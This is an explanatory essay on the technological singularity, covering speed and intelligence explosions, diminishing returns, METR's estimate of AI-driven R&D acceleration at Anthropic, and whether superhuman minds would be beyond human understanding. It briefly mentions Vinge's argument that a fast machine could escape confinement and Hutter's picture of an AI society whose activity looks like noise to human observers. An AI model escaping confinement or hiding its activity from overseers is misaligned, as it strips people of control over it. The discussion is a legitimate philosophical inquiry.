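The example of the dog shows that speed can't supply a missing ability, but not that fast human minds would achieve little. Dogs left to themselves for a thousand years don't build up a science, but people have gone from stone tools to quantum mechanics with roughly the same brains, by writing things down and building on them. A society of human-level minds running a million times faster might make the next thousand years of that progress in about nine hours, except for whatever it had to find out by experiment.

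The computer scientist Marcus Hutter separated the two cases more formally in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). In a speed explosion, computers become faster while the minds running on them stay the same. Hutter calls a software mind that takes part in the change an insider. It would notice nothing odd about its own society, because everything in it speeds up together, but the outside world would seem to slow down. An outsider, an unaccelerated human observer, would see the same society speed up. In an intelligence explosion, the minds themselves improve, so they can solve problems they could not have solved before, however much time they had.

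Chalmers noted that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, but that they would work well together. If a machine needs two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and the pattern continues, each generation takes half as much calendar time as the one before. Infinitely many generations then fit into four calendar years, by the same series that Solomonoff and Yudkowsky applied to computing speed.

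"Twice as intelligent" has no clear meaning, unlike "twice as fast", and Hutter showed how much the apparent growth of intelligence depends on the choice of scale. He and Shane Legg had earlier proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average success across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. If success in each environment is scored from 0 to 1, the average score, I, can approach 1 but never pass it, so its growth looks modest. But 1/(1 − I) rises without limit as I approaches 1. The table below shows both measures for a machine whose distance from a perfect score shrinks tenfold every year.

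| Year | I | 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 10,000 |

The same machine improves by less and less each year on the left-hand scale and tenfold a year on the right-hand scale. Which scale is more useful depends on what people want from the machine. If I is the chance of getting one step of a task right, then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of steps the machine takes to reach its first mistake. Someone who asks it single questions would barely notice any change after the first year, but someone who gives it projects with thousands of steps would see it go from hopeless to reliable.

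The power definition makes sense without an agreed unit of intelligence because it requires only a ranking. If one machine does better than every human at every task, it does so however one scores the tasks. Describing an "explosion" of intelligence, or claiming that a machine is a thousand times more intelligent than a person, requires more than a ranking.

### Diminishing returns

In the 1998 exchange about Vinge's essay, Robin Hanson disputed the idea that smarter minds would build still smarter ones at increasing speed, because designers usually make the easiest improvements first. He wrote that people who find the idea convincing often imagine a single engineer who makes itself 1% smarter, and assume that the next 1% will be just as hard. Although students learn how to learn, the value of further schooling eventually falls because schools teach the most valuable ideas early. Average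 IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers made engineers far more productive for decades, but the regular doubling of chip capacity (Moore's law) didn't speed up, because chips also became harder to design.

Hanson, an economist, added that a smarter or faster mind makes some kinds of work cheaper, which raises output once but doesn't necessarily make it grow faster from then on. He objects to treating intelligence as the cause of very fast growth, but not to the idea of such growth. His own models have the economy doubling in months once machines can replace workers.

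The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quantifies the growth that the intelligence explosion requires. If machine intelligence grew at 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most versions of the hypothesis require faster growth. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he doubts that such growth could continue over several orders of magnitude, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its defenders have given.

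His main evidence against it is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law held only because companies put vastly more labour and capital into that research.

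But the chip figures weaken the case for acceleration less than they seem to. A doubling every two years makes about 21 doublings over that period, so an eighteenfold rise in the research needed per doubling means that each took about 15% more work than the one before. In Solomonoff's series, the researchers run on the chips they improve, so acceleration stops only when each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. With a 15% increase, the series would still reach infinity, in about 4.7 years instead of four.

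This calculation favors an intelligence explosion by assuming that twice as much computing does twice as much research, with no waiting for factories or experiments. It also measures hardware rather than intelligence. Thorstad points out that some versions of the hypothesis imply that machines became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and asks what notion of intelligence could make that true and still support the conclusions people draw from it. His objection is strongest while people do the research, because their number can't double every year. It weakens as machines take over the work, so its strength today depends heavily on how much of the research they already do.

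### Acceleration inside Anthropic

The best evidence on that comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the results of an eleven-week investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the investigators held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included results for unreleased models.

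They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, they judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

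METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use, but was very uncertain about this figure. If that percentage refers to the extra speed, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Staff guessed in informal polls that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

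The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Hutter's point about scales also applies, because "twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year, and scoring the same tests differently could give a different ratio. The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to check.

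As for diminishing returns, METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident about this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Outsiders can't examine its reasons, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that bears most directly on Thorstad's objection. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster.

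Even so, the findings make it hard to deny that AI speeds up its own development at least somewhat. They don't establish that the acceleration will continue, since one doubling of the pace is much less than the sustained growth that Thorstad asks about. They also don't fit Good's expectation that the ultraintelligent machine would come first and the explosion afterwards. At Anthropic, people were still directing the research and using the models mainly as assistants, so the feedback began before any machine had surpassed people at every intellectual activity.

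### A surge instead of a singularity

The philosopher Max More argued in the 1998 exchange that the arrival of superintelligence might not change the world overnight. He had no doubt that machines would reach human level, but he expected that going from there to strong superhumanity would take years, decades or even centuries. He observed that human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't worked out how to raise it. A single machine may think much faster than a person, but a community of people can also divide up the work.

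More was even less convinced that a superintelligence would transform everything within weeks, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that it would need money, equipment and the cooperation of people and companies to change the physical world, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise around them.

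He acknowledged that his argument depends on there being few superintelligences, since a handful would hardly speed up the economy but widespread ones could. This is a serious weakness if superintelligences are software, which is easy to copy. He also made an exception for a world that already had advanced robotics and nanotechnology when superintelligence arrived, since physical changes would then take much less time.

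Nearly three decades later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a similar position on today's AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They don't treat this bottleneck as fixed, and ask whether testing could become faster too.

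They also question how far AI research can yet proceed without people. Most evaluations, including METR's index, use tasks whose success is easy to verify. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They limit this finding to current systems and plan to repeat the test as models improve.

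More and Vinge disagree partly about facts, such as how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI, and partly about what "singularity" means. Under the power definition, a world with superintelligent machines and slow institutions would already have had its singularity. More did not call this a singularity because he was thinking of a curve that goes nearly vertical.

### Where rate and power come apart

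Bostrom considered the opposite case in the same exchange, a world with mature nanotechnology but no superintelligence. The nanotechnology would include a machine that could assemble almost any object from its molecular parts. Technology would then progress very fast by today's standards, but he did not think there would be a singularity. Human engineers would still have to solve the huge problems of designing complex machines and medical instruments, and they would need several years before most products came from the new technology. Hanson's economy of machine workers is another example that doesn't require superintelligence, since the machines need only match the people they replace.

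Superintelligence could likewise come without fast growth. More's surge would be moderate if institutions were slow enough. Chalmers's argument allows decades between AI+ and AI++, and the economy might grow at an ordinary rate in that time. A superintelligence might also work on problems that add little to output, as many very intelligent people do. The definition of a superintelligence doesn't specify its goals or what others would allow it to do.

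Bostrom expected superintelligence and nanotechnology each to lead fairly soon to the other, so fast growth and superintelligence may arrive close together. The interval between them could still affect what happens to physical matter. If superintelligence came first, he wrote, there might still be a singularity, and important features of the world could change in a very short time, but the Earth would not become a giant computer within days.

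## The case that human understanding stops at a threshold

Superintelligent machines might leave the Earth looking the same for years while people lost all idea of what the machines were doing. On the threshold definition, that loss of understanding would be the singularity. Vernor Vinge, the definition's best-known defender, thought this loss would set superhuman minds apart from every earlier invention.

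"Beyond understanding" can mean at least four things, which writers often don't distinguish. People might be unable to predict events, follow them at the speed they happen, understand them even after a patient explanation, or control them.

| What people can't do | Familiar example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | A chess champion's next move, for an amateur | Waiting to see it |
| Follow at speed | A computer worm that spreads worldwide in minutes | Studying a record afterwards |
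| Grasp | Human conversation, for a goldfish | Perhaps nothing |
| Control | A hurricane, which forecasters can track and explain | More power, or better defences |

In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge gave the example of the Slammer worm. He recalled that within about 20 minutes it had reached nearly every computer it could infect. Nobody could follow its spread as it happened, but engineers had no trouble understanding it later.

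A threshold is permanent only if people cannot grasp what lies beyond it. The other failures, including failures of prediction and control, come in degrees, and people already live with all of them. They can also occur separately. Vinge's argument that a machine could escape confinement relied only on the machine's speed, so people might lose control of a mind they understood perfectly well. Prediction is also possible without understanding. In an email discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney pointed out that butterflies fly away from large animals, including people, and that this sometimes saves them from capture. Butterflies don't understand collectors, but they instinctively act as if large animals are dangerous, which is correct in the case of collectors.

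### The opaque wall

Vinge encountered the problem as a novelist. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology might do. In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their most extravagant ideas millions of years ahead, but their extrapolations now led to superhuman minds within decades. Even a story about an interplanetary civilisation, let alone a galactic empire, should therefore have characters whom no human author could write.

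In a 2012 interview, reprinted as *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge*, Vinge called Charles Stross's *Accelerando* probably the most courageous attempt to write about what comes after the singularity. The novel runs from about the 2010s to the 2070s. According to Vinge, Stross said that by the 2070s section he was no longer seriously claiming to describe what such a world would be like.

A novelist's difficulty is weak evidence about the future, because fiction needs characters whom readers can imagine being. A historian might describe a society that no novelist could bring to life. Vinge thought the wall was more than a problem of craft, and he explained why by comparing minds. In the same interview, he said that if a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Technology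 had changed enormously since Twain's day but human minds had not, so he could still understand what he had failed to foresee. Vinge thought people would lose this ability to catch up once progress consisted of making minds more intelligent than theirs.

Vinge used similar comparisons for years. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the notes for a talk, he wrote that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm" (Vinge, 2007). He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in an interview that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity".

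The goldfish example shows that some minds can't understand others however patiently anyone explains. But it doesn't establish how much more intelligent a machine would have to be before people were in the goldfish's position. In a message to the 1998 discussion, Vinge expected a change about as large as the difference between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)". Those two animals imply very different predictions. A chimpanzee can tell which of its keepers is angry and which has food, and it can learn to use some human tools. If people understood superintelligences as well as chimpanzees understand people, they would miss most of what was going on but would still understand some of it.

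Vinge also had a reason that doesn't rely on animals' limits. People explain each other's behaviour through ideas such as self-interest, loyalty and the fear of death, which assume separate, lasting individuals. In a 1996 sketch attached to his replies to critics, Vinge imagined a network of billions of reasoning nodes, many of them superhuman, that would merge into one huge mind to work on a hard problem, then break up into smaller ones, some perhaps of human size. The losers of a competition would continue as part of the winner. Ordinary psychology might explain very little in such a world. Still, Vinge described it in a few paragraphs that his readers could follow, comparing it to bacteria, which exchange genes, and to companies, which merge and split. A world can therefore be very strange and still be open to human understanding.

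### Foreseeing a smarter mind's choices

Another argument for the threshold starts from what prediction involves. The online forum LessWrong attributes to Vinge the principle that anyone who predicts an agent must be at least as smart as that agent. The reasoning behind it can be set out in four steps:

1. Suppose that a person could foresee every choice a smarter machine would make, in time to use the answer.
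2. In any situation, the person could then work out what the machine would do and do the same.
3. The person's choices would be as good as the machine's, so the person would be as smart as the machine in every way that affects choices.
4. But the machine is smarter, so the person can't foresee every choice it would make.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that we can't predict every choice, which is much weaker than showing that we can't predict any. Someone who could predict each of a champion's moves with 95% reliability would know the champion's play very well, yet would predict all 40 moves of a game correctly only about 13% of the time.

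People can also predict a result without predicting the moves that lead to it. An amateur may have no idea how a champion will win but be nearly certain that the champion will, and the stronger the champion, the safer the prediction. The amateur can predict the result because they know the champion is trying to win. If people didn't know a superintelligence's goals, they might foresee neither its actions nor their outcome. That unpredictability would be serious, but it would come from ignorance of the machine's goals, which the argument doesn't mention.

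LessWrong's summary infers limits on comprehension from limits on prediction, concluding that progress after this point would be beyond anything a mere human could imagine. That doesn't follow, since an amateur can often see why a move was good once someone explains it, even if they couldn't have predicted it. The argument also applies to any difference in ability, however small, including differences between people, so it can't identify a point in history at which understanding stops.

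### Cognitive closure

For people to be in the goldfish's position, there would have to be ideas they could not grasp even with unlimited time and help. Philosophers call this cognitive closure, a term from Colin McGinn, who used it in a 1989 paper on the mind–body problem. A mind is cognitively closed to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't be extended to grasp it. Closure is relative to a kind of mind, so a theory closed to rats might be open to monkeys, and one closed to monkeys might be open to people. It also implies nothing mysterious about the world, since electrons exist even though no monkey can form the concept of one.

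McGinn proposed that people cannot understand the property of the brain that explains consciousness. People learn about their experiences through introspection and about the brain's workings through observation, but neither method shows them both. McGinn thought that concepts formed from either source would never let people understand the link between the two, even though the link is natural and another kind of mind might find it simple.

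Closure is the inability to form the concepts that an explanation uses, which makes it different from slowness or a poor memory. Someone who can't keep a long proof in mind can write it down, and several people can divide up a project too large for one, but notes and colleagues don't help with closure. A standard example, from the linguist Noam Chomsky, is a maze in which the correct turns come at the prime-numbered junctions. Rats are good at mazes, but no amount of training would teach them this one, because they have no concept of a prime number.

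The usual argument for closure in people is an inference from other animals. Every other species seems to have limits on what it can understand. The same evolutionary process produced the human brain, and it favoured survival and reproduction, not the ability to understand everything, so it would be remarkable if humans had no such limits. Hutter makes a similar inference about intelligence. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms, and the difference is not just speed. He finds no good argument that people are near the top of the scale of possible biological intelligence, and even less reason to think so once software minds are included.

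Hutter's inference supports much more intelligent minds better than it supports closure, because such minds might know vastly more than people without knowing anything that people could not learn. He also considers that people may already be close to an upper limit on intelligence, in which case machines with enormous computing power would be "more intelligent but not incomprehensibly so". He doubts this but can't rule it out. The inference from animals also assumes that people differ from dogs in the way dogs differ from worms, which several of Vinge's critics reject because people have language and abstract thought.

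Defenders of closure also can't give an example of a concept that people are unable to form, because anyone who could state one would have formed it. They can only point to questions that people have long failed to answer, as McGinn did with consciousness, but a question that is merely very hard could also go unanswered that long.

### Watching from outside

Hutter also imagines the insiders' software society growing inward, using a fixed amount of matter. Outsiders, the unaccelerated humans, would lose their understanding of it in stages.

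The society's affairs soon move too fast to follow directly, so outsiders record them and watch in slow motion, falling further behind as they do. If the society ran a thousand times faster than human life, one day's recording would take almost three years to watch at a human pace, and by the end the society would have lived through about another 2,700 years. A thousand viewers could share the work, but each would see only a thousandth of what happened, and no fixed number of viewers could keep up if the society continued to accelerate.

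Eventually the recording equipment itself is too slow, and outsiders can measure only coarse statistical and thermodynamic properties, such as the heat the machine gives off. Hutter doubts that they would still connect these measurements with intelligence. The society would seem to them an interesting physical phenomenon, like a black hole seen from a safe distance. This is close to what Vinge had in mind when he chose his metaphor in 1982, since general relativity allows an outsider to learn only a black hole's mass, charge and spin. In his 1998 replies, Vinge also thought that people might mistake a superhuman creation for a force of nature. He had earlier suggested to Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, that alien civilisations may have become too weird for anyone to interact with, which would explain why people have found none.

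Much of this describes people failing to keep up rather than being unable to understand. Hutter accepts that if human intelligence were close enough to an upper limit, outsiders could understand the society from slow-motion records for as long as their technology could produce such records. The insiders might also choose to explain themselves at a pace people could absorb. Hutter replies that a human brain's capacity is bounded, and expects intelligent contact to end after a brief period. But a bounded capacity limits how much people can learn without necessarily putting any particular subject beyond them. Nobody can take in the lives of eight billion people either, so historians and journalists summarise.

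Hutter adds an argument from information theory. Insiders would have good reasons to compress their data, because compression saves memory and reveals regularities. A compression program shortens data by removing patterns. It can replace a thousand repetitions of a letter with the letter and a number, and it can shorten English text because some letters and words are easy to guess from those before them. Data compressed as far as possible have no patterns left, so they look like random noise. A society might therefore look more and more like noise from outside as it became more intelligent.

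Hutter also notes that producing too much information can destroy its value. A library of every possible book contains no information, because one sentence describes the whole collection. Finding the true history of the world there would take as much knowledge as writing it.

The noise argument is good evidence that outsiders could not eavesdrop, but much weaker evidence that they could not understand. A compressed file also looks almost random, yet anyone with the right program can open it, and the insiders would have that program. The argument also applies only to what the insiders store and send, so their other activities, such as running factories that produce better and better computers, would not have to look random to anyone.

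The insiders might see no threshold, because a society that speeds up uniformly seems normal from inside. Hutter adds that if the speed-up were hyperbolic, an endless future for the insiders would fit into a finite time outside, and the outside world would seem to them to stop. The opposite happens at a black hole, where the outside observer waits forever while an astronaut falling in experiences only a finite time. If the extra computing power went into creating more insiders instead of faster ones, each would remain about as intelligent as before. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable, since it would look like noise to outsiders and ordinary life to insiders.

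### Joining the insiders

If only people outside the transition lose track of it, they could avoid the threshold by becoming more intelligent as it happens. Hans Moravec made this objection as soon as he discussed the idea with Vinge in 1982. Vinge told Orban that Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he thought the transition would be smooth and clear to anyone whose intelligence rose with it. "I intend to ride that curve," Moravec said. Vinge granted that people's inability to understand superhuman minds might be "a moot point" if they became smarter along the way.

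Hutter thinks augmenting the brain only postpones the problem. The artificial part can keep growing but the biological one cannot, so the machine gradually does more of the thinking until the brain is superfluous. If the two parts began with equal computing power and the artificial one doubled every year, the brain would supply less than 0.1% of the total after ten years. Hutter calls this a gradual way of being sucked into the inside world. Either the connection between brain and machine eventually breaks down, or the person has in effect become software.

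Vinge raised a similar worry about identity in his 1998 message to the mailing list. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a receding horizon rather than a singularity, but he compared the change to an embryo growing into a child. The child contains everything the embryo was, yet it would be odd to say that the embryo understands the child's world. If a person can understand superintelligence only by becoming one, perhaps the original person never understands it.

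This depends on how gradual the change is and how much of the person survives it. Adults who have learned algebra normally say they understand it, even though they couldn't as infants. Vinge himself said in 2012 that most people feel they are the same person as far back as they can remember. The brain could also still have a role if it did only a small share of the computing, since a small part of a system can direct the rest.

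In his 1998 replies, Vinge described a superhuman of that kind. Its conscious mind might be no deeper than a human's, but it would receive the results of vast unconscious processing, so the being would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People already rely on mental processes they can't inspect. Such a being could follow its own decisions without being able to say how it reached most of them, and an ordinary person might understand it about as well as it understood itself.

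### A different horizon for each observer

In the 1998 exchange, the futurist Alexander Chislenko proposed replacing the singularity with a "concept horizon", because a horizon is relative to an observer, can be crossed at many points, and keeps moving. He expected periods of accelerating growth in many fields, which would outpace what unaugmented people could analyse or take part in, but he no longer expected a single event after which development would take off unpredictably.

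On this view, people reach the threshold at different times. Chislenko thought most people could already no longer understand the forces shaping civilisation. A future with more machines and more intelligent people would look about as confusing to them as the present, but would change faster. But he thought large research organisations might come to model the whole system better than anyone had before. Institutions could therefore understand more of what is happening even as their individual members understand less.

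Chislenko's account fits everyday experience better than the idea of a wall does. Few people could explain how their phone works or why their currency rose last week, though specialists can explain a good deal of both. But his account also makes the threshold definition much less dramatic. If most people crossed the horizon long ago and life went on, crossing it isn't the end of the human era. A defender of the wall would have to show that eventually no person or human institution will be able to understand what is happening, even with help.

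### The strong and the mild claim

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. They most often criticized his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas Vinge was used to hearing doubts that machines could ever match human minds. In his replies, he distinguished two versions of the claim.

In the **mild form**, progress and technology in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from those of the past and harder to know about. Vinge considered this "still very credible". In the **strong form**, people could not know or understand such a world at all. Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong form, but he admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Over the previous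 five or ten years, he had found that view increasingly plausible. In the email discussion that followed, Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked the word.

Vinge was still using this or similar language in 2008, when he told Orban that he was probably more convinced than most people that we can't see beyond the event horizon. In his 2007 talk, he concluded that a coming singularity makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. That conclusion follows from the strong form of the claim but not from the mild form, which implies only that planning is harder.

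The mild form is also the only one consistent with Vinge's own writing. He kept speculating about superhuman minds in essays and novels, and in his replies to the critics he wrote that if the transition were gradual, this would be "a matter of life and death". Such speculation could save lives only if people could get some of it right in advance.

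## The case that no such threshold exists

Vinge retreated to the mild form of his claim under pressure from people who largely shared his expectations. Conversations about the singularity tended to wander, so Hanson asked people to examine Vinge's version of it closely. He invited I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson, among others, but those three didn't take part. The participants included Bostrom, More, Yudkowsky, the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen and several science-fiction writers. Each could write up to 1,500 words, as Hanson explained in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998). Vinge answered each of them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join in on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would greatly extend human abilities.

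### General minds

Hanson expected a much wider variety of minds to appear within a century. But he thought the comparison with goldfish was misleading, because it only works if all minds sit on a single scale of intelligence and none can understand those well above it. In his view, whether one mind can understand another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and on how much it knows about minds. Goldfish don't understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, but people can think abstractly.

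He based this on a distinction in the theories of language, logic and computation between systems restricted to a narrow range of tasks and systems that are general. Many animals have impressive skills but can hardly abstract from their experience or pass it on. The computers of 1998 were general but had few useful skills. People combine general language with many skills, which is why their inventions spread and accumulate. If generality is what matters, people have already crossed the important line, and a superintelligence would be on the same side of it.

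Hanson took this too far when he wrote that some very stupid programs could already understand nearly anything explained to them in enough detail. He gave Cyc, a large collection of common-sense facts in logical notation, as an example of a smarter system that needed less detailed explanations. But a program can store a statement and draw valid inferences from it without understanding it in the sense that concerned Vinge. If that counted as understanding, people could understand a superintelligence by copying out its reasoning.

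His point about the sciences of mind is more persuasive. In *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998), Hanson wrote that psychology, computer science and related fields already let people imagine a "zoo of possible minds" and work out when each kind would be useful. Complexity alone would not make a superintelligence incomprehensible. The world would have to start producing minds that people can't imagine long before it ran out of ones they can, and the unimaginable minds would have to be the ones that mattered. Hanson saw little reason to expect this. Even if understanding the new minds took new concepts, he thought people could develop those concepts or learn them from someone else, as they had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. He expected knowledge of the future to fade gradually into a fog of possibilities, as it always has.

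He also argued that even if one person can handle only so much complexity, people working together have no such limit. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, gave examples in the emails of Finney and colleagues. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, so companies are arguably superhuman minds already, run by chief executives of ordinary intelligence who rely on enormous amounts of other people's work. But engineers can divide an aircraft into parts that one person can understand. A group would have much more trouble with an idea that made sense only as a whole.

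Vinge offered several intuitions against Hanson's view, then apologised that some of them assumed that superhuman minds would resemble distributed computer systems.

### Can people run any program?

Sullivan had a more formal reason to doubt that any mind could be incomprehensible. It comes from the theory of Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. A *universal* Turing machine can do the work of any other if its tape contains a description of that machine. The argument has five steps:

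1. A superintelligence running on a computer is carrying out a computation.
2. A universal machine can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.
3. A person with enough paper can follow a universal machine's rules.
4. So a person could carry out every step of the superintelligence's thinking.
5. So a person could understand whatever it understands.

In *Re: The Singularity* (1998), Sullivan argued that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer," provided that people don't run out of memory. He compared the gap between a person and a superintelligence to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. The second has about 4,000 times as much memory, but they are the same kind of machine, unlike a computer and a wristwatch.

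The first four steps are plausible given unlimited time and memory, which no person has. Suppose the machine performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person performs one a second without stopping. Working through one second of the machine's thinking would take the person about 32 million years. Eight billion people could finish in a day and a half if they could divide the work perfectly, but they couldn't, because many steps would depend on the results of earlier ones.

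The fifth step doesn't follow even with unlimited time, because a person can carry out every rule of a program without knowing what the program is doing. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied to Sullivan that someone who simulated another person's neurons by hand would probably never glimpse that person's thoughts. He also gave the mathematical example of a process whose output no Turing machine with fewer than 10¹⁸ states can produce. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, so it could represent small pieces of the process but never the whole.

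The comparison between states and synapses is rough, and the example may not support Yudkowsky's point. A process with no shorter description could consist largely of a huge list of arbitrary facts, like a telephone directory. Nobody can keep a whole directory in mind, but there may be nothing in it to understand. A more capable mind would store more of the list without gaining any insight that people lacked.

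His second example avoids this problem. A program might be short enough for a person to memorise, but so dense that the important facts about it involve too many properties interacting on too many levels. The person would know every line but still be unable to form an overall picture of what it did. This seems possible, though Yudkowsky gave no example of such a program. He also thought that the observable behaviour of superintelligences might be simple, even if no person could understand their thoughts.

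Understanding doesn't require running the computation either. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* mentioned the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. A student can learn its three-line definition in an afternoon, but its value at (4, 2) has 19,729 digits. The commenter could in principle calculate the value at (5, 5) given unlimited paper and time, but this would have little to do with understanding it. People often understand a thing by fitting it into what they already know, without working through all its details. Universality therefore doesn't guarantee understanding or limit it.

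The dispute was also partly about words. Eugene Leitl, whom Sullivan was answering, had written that if he could understand a superintelligence to a meaningful extent, it wouldn't be one, which makes incomprehensibility part of the definition. Sullivan used "superintelligence" for minds that were bigger and faster but that people could eventually understand, even if their understanding was out of date by the time they had it. He accepted that minds a thousand times faster than people might overwhelm them in practice. Vinge told Sullivan that he didn't expect superhumans to explain why anything exists at all or to compute with infinite numbers, so he wasn't defending the kind of mind that Sullivan found hardest to believe in.

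### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, later defended a similar view with a different answer to the problem of time and memory. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he claims that people can explain anything that can be explained. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*David Deutsch*) that the brain is already a universal computer, so its hardware is limited only in speed and memory, and technology can increase both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

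Deutsch gave a similar answer to the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks aliens might comprehend something beyond quantum mechanics that people can't, just as people comprehend quantum mechanics and apes can't. If grasping some idea required a special part of the brain, that part would still work by sending electrical signals and adjusting chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it. He even guessed that someone could in principle program an ape's brain with a human intellect, though he thought it would be highly immoral.

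Patel doubted that people could expand their brains so easily. He also pointed out that more than one in five American adults score at the lowest level of a literacy survey and can't, for example, add up a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that unless they had brain damage, the obstacle was their "software", which includes their culture and what they want to learn. This makes his theory hard to test, because he can attribute almost any failure to understand to upbringing or a lack of interest.

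A commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that a truly universal machine needs infinite memory, which no brain has. People also can't wipe and reload their brains, so their built-in ways of thinking might restrict them permanently. "There's no jump to universality because there is no jump to infinity," the commenter wrote. The same objection applies to AI because it is also finite, but its limits might be much higher.

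Another commenter accepted that an augmented version of themselves could understand anything, but argued that this later self couldn't explain it to them now, any more than an adult could explain to a kindergartner what the mathematics of symmetry has to do with semiconductors. The child could learn to carry out each operation but would have no idea what it was for. This is compatible with Deutsch's view, since the child can grow up and understand. But his argument then rules out a threshold only for people who can and do augment themselves.

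### Having a theory without grasping it

Deutsch and Sullivan tried to show that nothing is beyond human understanding. The philosophers Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, took on the easier task of showing that McGinn's argument about consciousness doesn't establish such a limit. McGinn claimed that people cannot reach the true theory of how the brain produces consciousness. To show this, he would need to identify a limit that comes from the human mind and not from, say, the edge of the visible universe. The limit would also have to hold in principle and completely prevent people from reaching the true theory.

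According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn's evidence is that no answer seems to make sense, which concerns a feeling of bewilderment. They distinguish being unable to *find* a true theory from being unable to *grasp* it intuitively once one has it. This gives four possible situations:

| Can people find the true theory? | What can they grasp? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The true theory | The Earth moves round the sun |
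| Yes | Not the true theory | Perhaps quantum superposition |
| No | A false theory | Existing theories of consciousness, if McGinn is right |
| No | Not the true theory, even if someone gave it to them | The true theory of consciousness, if McGinn is right |

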